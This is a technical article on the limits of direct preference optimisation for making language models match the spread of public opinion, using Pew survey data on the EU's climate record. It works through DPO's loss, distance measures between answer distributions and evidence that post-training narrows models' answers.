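# Limits of direct preference optimisation for matching diverse belief distributions

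## The target distribution and how DPO learns from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the usual way of fitting a model to human judgements. Both methods suit tasks on which people mostly agree about what a better answer looks like. But people disagree on many questions, and then it is much less obvious what the trained model should produce.

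Take a survey question. In February 2021 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults how good a job the European Union was doing in dealing with climate change. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2021), 6% chose "very good", 56% "somewhat good", 24% "somewhat bad" and 8% "very bad", while the last 6% did not know or refused to answer. Now suppose someone puts the same question to a language model a hundred times, and the model is free to answer differently each time. What should come back? One candidate is "somewhat good" a hundred times over, since most people hold that view. Another is "somewhat good" about 56 times, "somewhat bad" about 24 times, and so on down the list. (Only about: in a hundred draws the count for "somewhat good" would typically wander by five or so either way.)

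The second candidate makes sense because a language model is a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and sampling draws one answer according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model in this role a policy and write it π(y | x).

A policy ranges over texts, however, and a survey counts stances. "Europe has made real progress, if slowly" and "Fairly well, on the whole" are different texts with the same verdict. The stance that an answer expresses is its belief. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, who tested DPO on national opinions and give the European Union question as an example, split the policy accordingly:

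$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} p(y \mid b, x)\, p(b \mid x)$$

Here p(b | x) is the probability that the model takes stance b on the question, and p(y | b, x) is the probability that it then words that stance as y. Only p(b | x) has a counterpart in the survey, the target distribution, which gives the share of a stated population that holds each belief. Yao and colleagues calculate each share by dividing the number of people who hold that belief by the number who hold any of the listed beliefs. They also allow people to set the target by hand for reasons of fairness, in which case it reflects a choice about what is fair and no longer describes anybody's opinions.

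### Whose shares, and how well anyone knows them

The words "a stated population" matter a good deal. Pew put the same question to Germans in the same spring:

| Answer | US adults | German adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 6% | 8% |
| Somewhat good | 56% | 41% |
| Somewhat bad | 24% | 36% |
| Very bad | 8% | 11% |
| Don't know or refused | 6% | 4% |

A model that matched the American column exactly would answer "somewhat good" 15 points more often than Germans do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, ask whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. Developers cannot settle that question with survey data.

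The national population also contains smaller ones. *In Response to Climate Change* (Bell, Poushter and colleagues, 2021), the report that accompanied the Pew survey, found that 87% of American liberals and 28% of American conservatives worried that climate change would harm them personally. A national average hides such gaps and can also hide a model's errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right.

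The target is also an estimate. The American column is based on 2,596 members of an online panel, whose answers Pew weighted to make the sample resemble the adult population. Bell and colleagues report a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, so the true share for "somewhat good" could easily be 54% or 58%. They warn that question wording can add further error or bias. The response rate is also only 4% when people who declined to join the panel or later left it are counted. Missing the published figure by a point or two is therefore not evidence of a fault in the model.

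Most of the research on this problem takes its targets from surveys of this kind, through a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and calculated the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They caution that these surveys were not designed for evaluating language models. One resulting problem is that the "don't know or refused" row combines people who had no opinion with people who would not give one, so it is hard to say what a model would be representing if it declined to answer 6% of the time.

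### Three aims, and the objection to matching shares

Matching shares is one of three ways of doing justice to disagreement that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish. Under Overton pluralism (named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion), the model covers the range of reasonable views. On the European Union question, a good answer would set out the case for calling the EU's record good and the case for calling it bad. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a specified perspective, such as that of a campaigner who wants faster cuts in emissions. Under distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this division and lists GlobalOpinionQA among the widely used benchmarks for distributional pluralism.

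A model can succeed at one aim and fail at another. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and told it to answer as someone from Russia would. It put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among actual Russians the figures were about 31% and 42.1%. The instruction changed the model's answer a great deal, but the result was an exaggerated version of Russian opinion. Whether DPO can reproduce the divided opinions of a population is a question about distributional pluralism alone. A DPO-trained model could fail at this and still write an excellent summary of the debate.

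On the first page of the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues make a serious case against wanting a model to match shares at all. If half of all people believe a misconception, a developer wants the model to know about it but not to assert it in half of its answers. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but write code the way the rare good programmer does. On this view, the whole purpose of preference training is to choose the best behaviour out of everything a model has absorbed. The objection is stronger where safety is at stake. If 8% of people would give dangerous advice, a model that faithfully copies the population will give it 8% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that matches shares will voice a harmful opinion as often as the opinion is common, and that randomness is unwelcome wherever a model's behaviour needs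 tight control.

The aim applies only to prompts without one correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. A misconception that evidence can refute is still wrong however many people hold it, which answers the first half of the objection. The aim does apply to the European Union question. How much the EU emits has a right answer, but whether that amounts to a "somewhat good job" depends on what one expected of it.

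This reply seems right but incomplete. Someone still has to sort the prompts, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that the boundary of what is reasonable is hard to define. The reply also does little for a person who asks a chatbot the question once. That person gets one sampled answer, which has an 8% chance of being "very bad job", with no indication that most people think otherwise. An answer that covers the range of views would probably serve them better.

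The case for matching shares is strongest when someone draws many answers and cares about the totals, as when researchers simulate a population or test a survey on a model before paying for human respondents. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. In such uses, even the misconception belongs in the output, because a simulated public in which nobody is mistaken would be unrealistic. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

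### From comparisons to a loss

DPO shortens the RLHF procedure. RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate good example answers. The resulting model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the starting point that later training should stay close to. Developers then sample two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks one. The resulting preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l (l for "loser"). A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give every answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce answers that score highly.

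To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer one score, r(x, y), and holds that the difference between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages. Each answer has a single score regardless of who is judging it, so the same score applies to respondents who think the EU is doing well and to those who think it is doing badly.

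A policy that simply chased the highest score would end up giving one answer. Xiao and colleagues describe a pair in which 51% of labellers prefer the first answer. An accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score and does nothing else will then give it every time. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

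$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the reference policy matched the American survey exactly, and training then produced a policy that always answers "somewhat good". The divergence of the new policy from the reference is log(1/0.56), or about 0.58. The divergence of the reference from the new policy is infinite, because the reference gives answers to which the new policy assigns zero probability. The training objective is the expected score minus β (beta) times the divergence from the reference, so a smaller β lets the preferences move the model further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only reliable on answers like those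 it learned from, and the penalty preserves some diversity in what the model generates.

Their contribution was to get rid of the reward model. For any set of scores, one can write down exactly which policy maximises the penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues ran that formula backwards, so that the policy reveals the scores. The score of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term would be hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that needs nothing beyond the policy, the reference policy and the pairs:

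$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The subscript θ stands for the weights of the model being trained. The fraction is an answer's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference policy. Its logarithm is positive if the answer has gained probability and negative if it has lost some, and multiplying the logarithm by β gives the answer's score, s(y). The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The function σ converts the margin into a predicted chance that a labeller would choose y_w, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that chance is small. 𝔼 denotes the average over the pairs in the dataset.

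Suppose the survey options are one-phrase answers, and the reference policy gives "somewhat good" with probability 50% and "somewhat bad" with probability 30%. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both fractions are 1, the margin is zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Training on pairs that favour "somewhat good" might then move the probabilities to 60% and 20%. With β at 0.1, the value Yao and colleagues used, the margin becomes 0.1 × (log 1.2 − log 0.667), or about 0.06, and the predicted preference is 51.5%. A ten-point shift in each probability therefore raises the predicted preference by only 1.5 points. If labellers prefer "somewhat good" more than 51.5% of the time, further training will widen the margin.

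Training on a pair increases the margin by favouring the preferred answer and discouraging the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between them, the preferred answer can still lose probability as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more. The update is stronger when the current scores misorder the pair more badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Their method needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as its advantages over RLHF.

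The loss does not include the target distribution. The survey's 56% can influence training only through which answers labellers preferred, in which pairs. The original experiments did not test for matching shares either. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred DPO's output to a reference text, and on summaries of forum posts DPO won about 61% of the time against 57% for RLHF. Both figures come from sampling at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next word and a hundred requests produce essentially the same summary. That is a sensible way to test a summariser, but it does not measure proportions, even though two judges in one of the paper's human comparisons agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

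### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the trouble in this subject comes from sliding between figures that all look like percentages of opinion.

The share of people who hold a belief is what the survey reports: 56% of American adults say "somewhat good".

The share of people who prefer one answer to another differs from the share who hold that belief, and it depends on the alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone picks the answer nearer to their own view and that the "don't know" group splits evenly. "Somewhat good", which has 56% support as a belief, then gets 65% of the choices against "somewhat bad". It gets 91% against "very good", because everyone who thinks the EU is doing badly also picks it over "very good". With real labellers, the figures would be an even less reliable guide to belief, since a person may choose an answer because it reads better.

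Another quantity is the probability that a model gives an answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model trained with RLHF and a related method whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

Varied output is not evidence that a model matches the target distribution. A model that gave each of the five survey answers 20% of the time would be as varied as the options allow, but it would still understate "somewhat good" by 36 points. A model could also phrase "somewhat good" in a hundred ways without ever expressing another view. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that a concentrated distribution may be appropriate where a population agrees.

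## How the gap between a model and its target is measured

For a survey question with five answer options, measuring the gap means reducing the differences between the public's five percentages and the model's five to a single number. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula can change which of two models is rated closer to the public. The method used to obtain the model's percentages can affect that result more than the choice of formula does.

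### Four measures on one question

Write P for the target distribution and Q for the model's distribution, both over the same list of beliefs b. The simplest measure is total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b |P(b) - Q(b)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match.

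The American shares for the European Union question were 6%, 56%, 24%, 8% and 6%. A model that always answers "somewhat good" misses these by 6, 44, 24, 8 and 6 points. Half the sum of these gaps is 44 points, a total variation of 0.44. A model that gives each of the five answers 20% of the time has gaps of 14, 36, 4, 12 and 14 points, for a total variation of 0.40. The two scores are almost the same, although the first model shows no disagreement and the second shows as much as the options allow, so an average of 0.42 over a thousand questions could come from either failure.

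The KL divergence, which also serves as the penalty for leaving the reference policy, can compare a model with a survey. The divergence of the survey distribution P from the model distribution Q is the average of log(P(b)/Q(b)) over the survey's answers, so it is infinite if the model never gives an answer that somebody chose. This happens easily when researchers estimate Q from samples. If 6% of respondents answered "very good", even a model that matches the survey exactly has about a 16% chance of never giving that answer in thirty samples, which would make the measured divergence infinite.

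The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because M, the average of the two distributions, gives some probability to every answer that appears in either. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. For the model that always says "somewhat good", M is 3%, 78%, 12%, 4% and 3%. The target's Kullback–Leibler divergence from M is 0.119 and the model's is 0.248. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is their average, 0.184, so the distance is 0.43.

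The table also includes two milder failures. In one, the model never produces "very bad", and those 8 points go to "somewhat bad". In the other, the model still produces every answer, but 8 points move from "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad".

| Model | Total variation | KL, target from model | KL, model from target | Jensen–Shannon distance (natural log) | Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
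| Always "somewhat good" | 0.44 | infinite | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20% for each answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Never "very bad" | 0.08 | infinite | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 8 points moved, every answer kept | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Total variation is the same for the last two models, although one has lost an opinion that 8% of Americans hold and the other expresses every opinion at a slightly wrong rate. The Jensen–Shannon distance is more than twice as large for the model that lost the opinion, so it is useful alongside total variation when the concern is losing minority opinions. Wu and Bodhwani still recommend checking separately for missing answers, since a single score can be small for many reasons.

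The last two columns differ only in the base of the logarithm. The maximum distance is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2. Suppose one paper reports 0.38 in base 2 and another reports 0.35 in natural logarithms. The second model is further from its target, despite the smaller number, because 0.35 converts to 0.42 in base 2. Mistaking the divergence for the distance, which is its square root, causes an even larger error. The divergence for the one-answer model is 0.18, which would suggest a fairly good model if read as a distance. Yao and colleagues report average Jensen–Shannon distances for both DPO and their proposed alternative, so the same care applies to those results.

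The same answers can score worse under other measures. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models with human experts on a security survey. The models looked close to the experts under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most looked far off under a score based on chi-square, which divides each squared gap by the expected count. Some of that contrast comes from the score's formula, 1/(1 + χ²), which falls to one half when χ² reaches 1 and is not calibrated to the Jensen–Shannon scale. A distance is hard to interpret without reference points on its own scale, such as the scores of the one-answer model and the uniform model.

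### Ordered answers and "don't know"

None of these measures takes account of the order of the answers. If a model shifts 20 points from "somewhat good" to "very good", its total variation is 0.20. If it shifts them to "very bad" instead, its total variation is again 0.20, though most people would call that a worse mistake. Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance) counts how far the probability has to travel. For K answers in order, it adds up the gaps between the running totals:

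$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(P(j)-Q(j)\big)\right|$$

The shift to "very good" now costs 0.20, since 20% of the probability moves one step. The shift to "very bad" costs 0.40.

"Don't know or refused" has no position in this order. A program that leaves it at the end of the list treats it as a more negative view of the European Union than "very bad". The usual solution is to drop it and rescale the remaining shares, which become 6.4%, 59.6%, 25.5% and 8.5%. On these four answers, the model that always gives "somewhat good" has a Wasserstein distance of 0.49, and the uniform model has 0.51. Total variation ranks the uniform model as closer, at 0.35 compared with 0.40. The uniform model does worse under Wasserstein distance because it puts half its answers at the two extremes, which few Americans chose.

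If "don't know" answers are dropped, a model that declines to answer nine times out of ten can still score a gap of zero, provided its remaining answers fall in the right proportions. The rate of non-answers therefore needs to be reported separately. This rate can differ greatly from the human one. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini put 5.1% of average Americans under "refused", against 0.7% in the real surveys.

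Some questions, such as which of several countries is the closest ally, have answers with no natural order. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses earth mover's distance for questions with ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon distance for the rest. Even for ordered answers, the earth mover's formula assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart. Going from "somewhat good" to "somewhat bad" counts the same as going from "somewhat good" to "very good", although only the first turns a positive answer into a negative one.

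### Three ways to read out a model's distribution

The probability that a model takes a stance is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Researchers can't compute this sum directly, so they use three substitutes.

One way to estimate a model's distribution of answers is to show it the question with lettered options and look at the probability it assigns to each letter as its next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). This takes a single pass and involves no sampling error. But the model may favour whichever option comes first, or it may be likely to start with a phrase such as "My answer is", which leaves little probability for the letters. Commercial providers also often reveal probabilities for only the top twenty or so tokens, or for none. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of obtaining answers from models,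 using 32 million simulated answers. The study presented the same questions with full-text or lettered options, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well each method's answers agreed across the four versions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In the largest models, agreement reached 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for free-text answers that the model afterwards sorted into options.

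Another approach is to ask the question many times, let the model answer in its own words, and have a judge, usually another language model, sort the answers into the survey's categories. This comes closest to what users would see, but it is expensive, introduces sampling noise and judging errors, and depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Rare answers are the hardest to detect. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests to Llama 3.3 70B for a flight destination produced only two destinations.

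The third approach is to prompt the model for the shares, for instance as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". In the flight experiment, one such request produced 35 destinations. This approach takes little compute and works with any model. But the reply reflects the model's information about people's opinions, which may have little to do with how it answers the question itself. A model could report that 56% of Americans answer "somewhat good" and still give that answer every time.

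Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model the probability of heads for a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt, although the model could state the right probability and write out a believable run of thirty flips. The same happened when they asked models to answer as particular groups would on political surveys, the GlobalOpinionQA questions and a new set of book ratings. GPT-4's average total variation was 0.229 when it stated the shares, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities. Giving every option the same share, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better than this baseline with the first two methods and much worse with the third.

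Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities underestimate models. That is right if the purpose is to estimate public opinion, and they suggest a sensible workaround, which is to have the model state the share for each answer and then use an ordinary random number generator to draw answers from those shares. But distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer, so the concentrated token probabilities may be the fault itself. When the researchers flattened GPT-4's probabilities by a factor chosen to fit the human data, total variation fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The information about other answers was therefore present, but those answers had too little probability. Llama 3 70B barely improved, from 0.495 to 0.469, so flattening doesn't work for every model.

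The sequence of thirty answers falls in between. The model has its earlier answers in context and can balance the next one against them, which it cannot do when it answers each user in a separate conversation.

The read-out that gives a model its best score also depends on how the model was trained. *SimBench* (2025) found that token probabilities work reasonably well for base models, which have learned only to predict text, while models tuned to follow instructions do far better when they state the shares. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models state distributions more accurately than they sample them, but that models trained on records of human behaviour tend to do the opposite. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling distributions and last at stating them. A test of whether preference training has made a model's answers worse should therefore examine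 the answers themselves. Yao and colleagues make this easier by training their models to begin each answer with a label for the belief, so that the first token does indicate the stance.

### Sampling and stating compared in matched models

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two abilities in models before and after post-training, which is whatever developers do to a base model to make it a usable assistant. The researchers took 59 four-option economic questions from a 2019 wave of Pew's American Trends Panel. They asked each question under seven conditions: once for Americans in general, and once each for Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with upper incomes and Protestants. They tested three matched pairs of models, one from Qwen3 at 14 billion parameters and two from Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion.

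To sample opinions, the researchers drew 100 free-text answers per question, and a language model sorted them into the four options. Base models continued an interview transcript. The researchers instructed post-trained models to play a survey participant and sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. To obtain stated shares, they asked each model for percentages. The table gives the average distances over the seven conditions.

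| Model | Sampled: total variation | Sampled: Wasserstein | Stated: total variation | Stated: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
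| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

When sampled, the base model was closer to the public than the post-trained model in all three pairs and under all seven conditions. When stating shares, the post-trained model was usually closer. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter pair, where the base model had slightly lower total variation and the post-trained model had slightly lower Wasserstein distance, but these differences are too small to mean much on 59 questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated shares, had the lowest total variation of all at 0.142.

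The base models did better than the models they were compared with, but both performed poorly. Averaged over the conditions, the 32-billion-parameter base model had a total variation of 0.274, no better than giving every option an equal share. Across the 21 combinations of base model and condition, the base models beat equal shares only 11 times on total variation but 20 times on Wasserstein distance, which suggests that their errors mostly fell on neighbouring answers.

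The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Base and post-trained models received different prompts. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a test sample (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and it discarded between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers as unusable. If the discarded answers favoured one opinion, the results would be biased. But Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured first-token probabilities, which need no judge, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the base model did better at every size.

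These results do not isolate DPO's effect, because they compare the models before and after all of post-training, which for Olmo 3 includes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models varied in meaning after each stage, on 15 tasks such as summarising and story writing. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, DPO another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In a sister line trained on the reasoning of only two other models, fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO only 4%, because little variety was left to lose. DPO can therefore account for a substantial part of the narrowing, but how much depends on the training that came before it. These figures also do not show how far DPO moved the models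 from any population's views, because they measure variety rather than distance from survey responses.

### The score of a perfect model

A model that matched the public exactly would still not score zero, because both sides of the comparison are samples. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an approximate formula for the total variation that n independent answers from the right distribution will show on average:

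$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_b \sqrt{P(b)\,(1-P(b))}$$

For the European Union question, this gives a total variation of about 0.12 with thirty model answers, 0.07 with a hundred and 0.02 with a thousand. The survey also adds noise. Pew's margin of error matches that of a simple random sample of about 1,300 people, which alone produces a total variation of about 0.02. With a hundred model answers, the combined total is still about 0.07, so the easiest improvement is to draw more answers from the model.

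Reading token probabilities or asking a model to state the shares avoids the noise of sampling its answers, which gives these methods a small advantage over sampling. Meister and colleagues calculated that thirty draws from the true distribution would score 0.115 on their benchmark. Some of the difference between GPT-4's 0.229 for stated shares and 0.278 for a sequence of thirty may come from this noise. Subtracting 0.115 from the score of a model that is far off would overcorrect, because noise moves some of its answer shares towards the target and others away, and so adds less to the total than it does for a perfect model. The gap of 0.15 between the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models is far larger than sampling noise could produce.

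The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. For an option that half of people choose, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) puts the expected error from 500 independent simulated respondents at 1.8 percentage points. If those respondents share only 57 distinct prompts, their answers are not independent, so the effective sample is 57 and the expected error rises to 5.3 points.

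### Errors that cancel out across groups

Errors about groups can cancel out in a national score, because a population's distribution is the weighted average of its groups' distributions:

$$P(b) = \sum_g w_g\, P(b \mid g)$$

Here w_g is the share of the population in group g. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, where the model swaps an 80% group with a 20% group, total variation is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group.

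The remedy is to measure each group separately, but smaller groups have noisier targets. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that one wave of a large American panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. With thirty respondents and four equally popular answers, even a perfect model would have an expected gap of about 0.13. Unless the measure corrects for this noise, any model will appear to match small groups less well than large ones.

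Another check is whether a model reproduces the size of the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation between every pair of their six demographic groups, first among real respondents and then among simulated ones. Sampled base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models doubled them, and were less accurate about which groups differ most. Such a model might get the national average about right and still exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans.

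Models also have trouble combining identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the opinions of real respondents with two characteristics are close to the sum of each characteristic's effect. In the eight models they tested, however, the error for a pair of characteristics was more like the error for one of them alone than the sum of both errors in 75–82% of cases. The other characteristic was disproportionately race or religion, the two that mattered most to real opinions.

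### Why variety cannot replace a distance

Because narrow output is such a common fault, it is tempting to measure variety alone. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely:

$$H(Q) = -\sum_b Q(b)\log Q(b)$$

The American answers have an entropy of 1.21 in natural logarithms. Swapping two of the shares, so that 56% say "very bad" and 8% say "somewhat good", leaves the entropy unchanged, because the formula ignores which answer has which share. But the swapped answers have a total variation of 0.48 from the real survey, worse than the 0.44 of the model that always says "somewhat good" and has zero entropy.

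Variety of wording is an even poorer guide. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one post-trained Olmo 3 model, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct phrases would have shown a large gain in diversity.

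## The distribution DPO settles on when people disagree

A language model's design allows it to answer a survey question in the same proportions as the public. At each step, the model assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates those numbers and rescales them into probabilities. If five labels stand for the five answers to the European Union question, some set of five numbers will give 6%, 56%, 24%, 8% and 6%. The model can just as easily represent a public split between two extremes, with 45% on each end and 10% in the middle.

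A language model cannot represent every next-token distribution, though the exceptions matter little here. The model computes each token's score as the dot product of two vectors, one for the context so far and one for the token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if these vectors have too few dimensions, the model must give the wrong distribution in at least one context. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) shows that the model cannot produce some next-word distributions with several peaks. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives a simple case, in which the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram. The scores for "king" and "woman" then have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", so the model cannot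 give "king" and "woman" 50% each and the other words nothing.

This problem is unlikely to arise with only a handful of answer labels in a model whose vectors have a thousand or more dimensions. Yao and colleagues also brought the same models much closer to national opinion by using a different loss. The limit therefore probably comes from what DPO's loss rewards.

### A single pair of answers

Take two answers, i and j, and let q be the share of comparisons between them that i wins. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers i to j. Over many comparisons, the average DPO loss for the pair is

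$$L(m) = -\,q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Here m is the margin of i over j. The first term comes from the comparisons that i wins and the second from those it loses. The slope of this curve is σ(m) − q. While the predicted preference σ(m) is below q, the slope is negative and training raises the margin. Once the prediction is above q, training lowers it. The loss is smallest where σ(m) equals q, which means that the margin equals the log-odds of the preference:

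$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)} - \log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}\right] = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For the European Union question, q depends on how researchers make the pairs. Yao and colleagues drew the preferred belief from the survey distribution and the rejected belief at random. If each remaining answer is equally likely to be the rejected one, "somewhat good" beats "somewhat bad" in 56 pairs for every 24 it loses, so q is 70%. This assumption is generous, because pairs made this way match the survey's shares exactly, and real labellers' choices may not.

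The log-odds of 70% are log(56/24), or 0.847, and the margin must reach that figure whatever β is. The margin is β times the difference in log-ratios, so at β = 0.1 the difference must reach 8.47. This means the odds of "somewhat good" against "somewhat bad" must grow about 4,800-fold from their value in the reference policy. If the reference gives the two answers 50% and 30% of the time, the odds start at 1.67 to 1 and reach about 8,000 to 1 after full training.

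When people disagree, conflicting pairs pull DPO in opposite directions. The calculation above suggests that they settle at a definite margin, where the predicted preference of 70% is exactly right. But when β is small, that margin produces an enormous difference in how often the model gives each answer. Yao and colleagues instead explain DPO's trouble with divided opinion by arguing that the losses from conflicting pairs can cancel each other out, which doesn't quite match the calculation.

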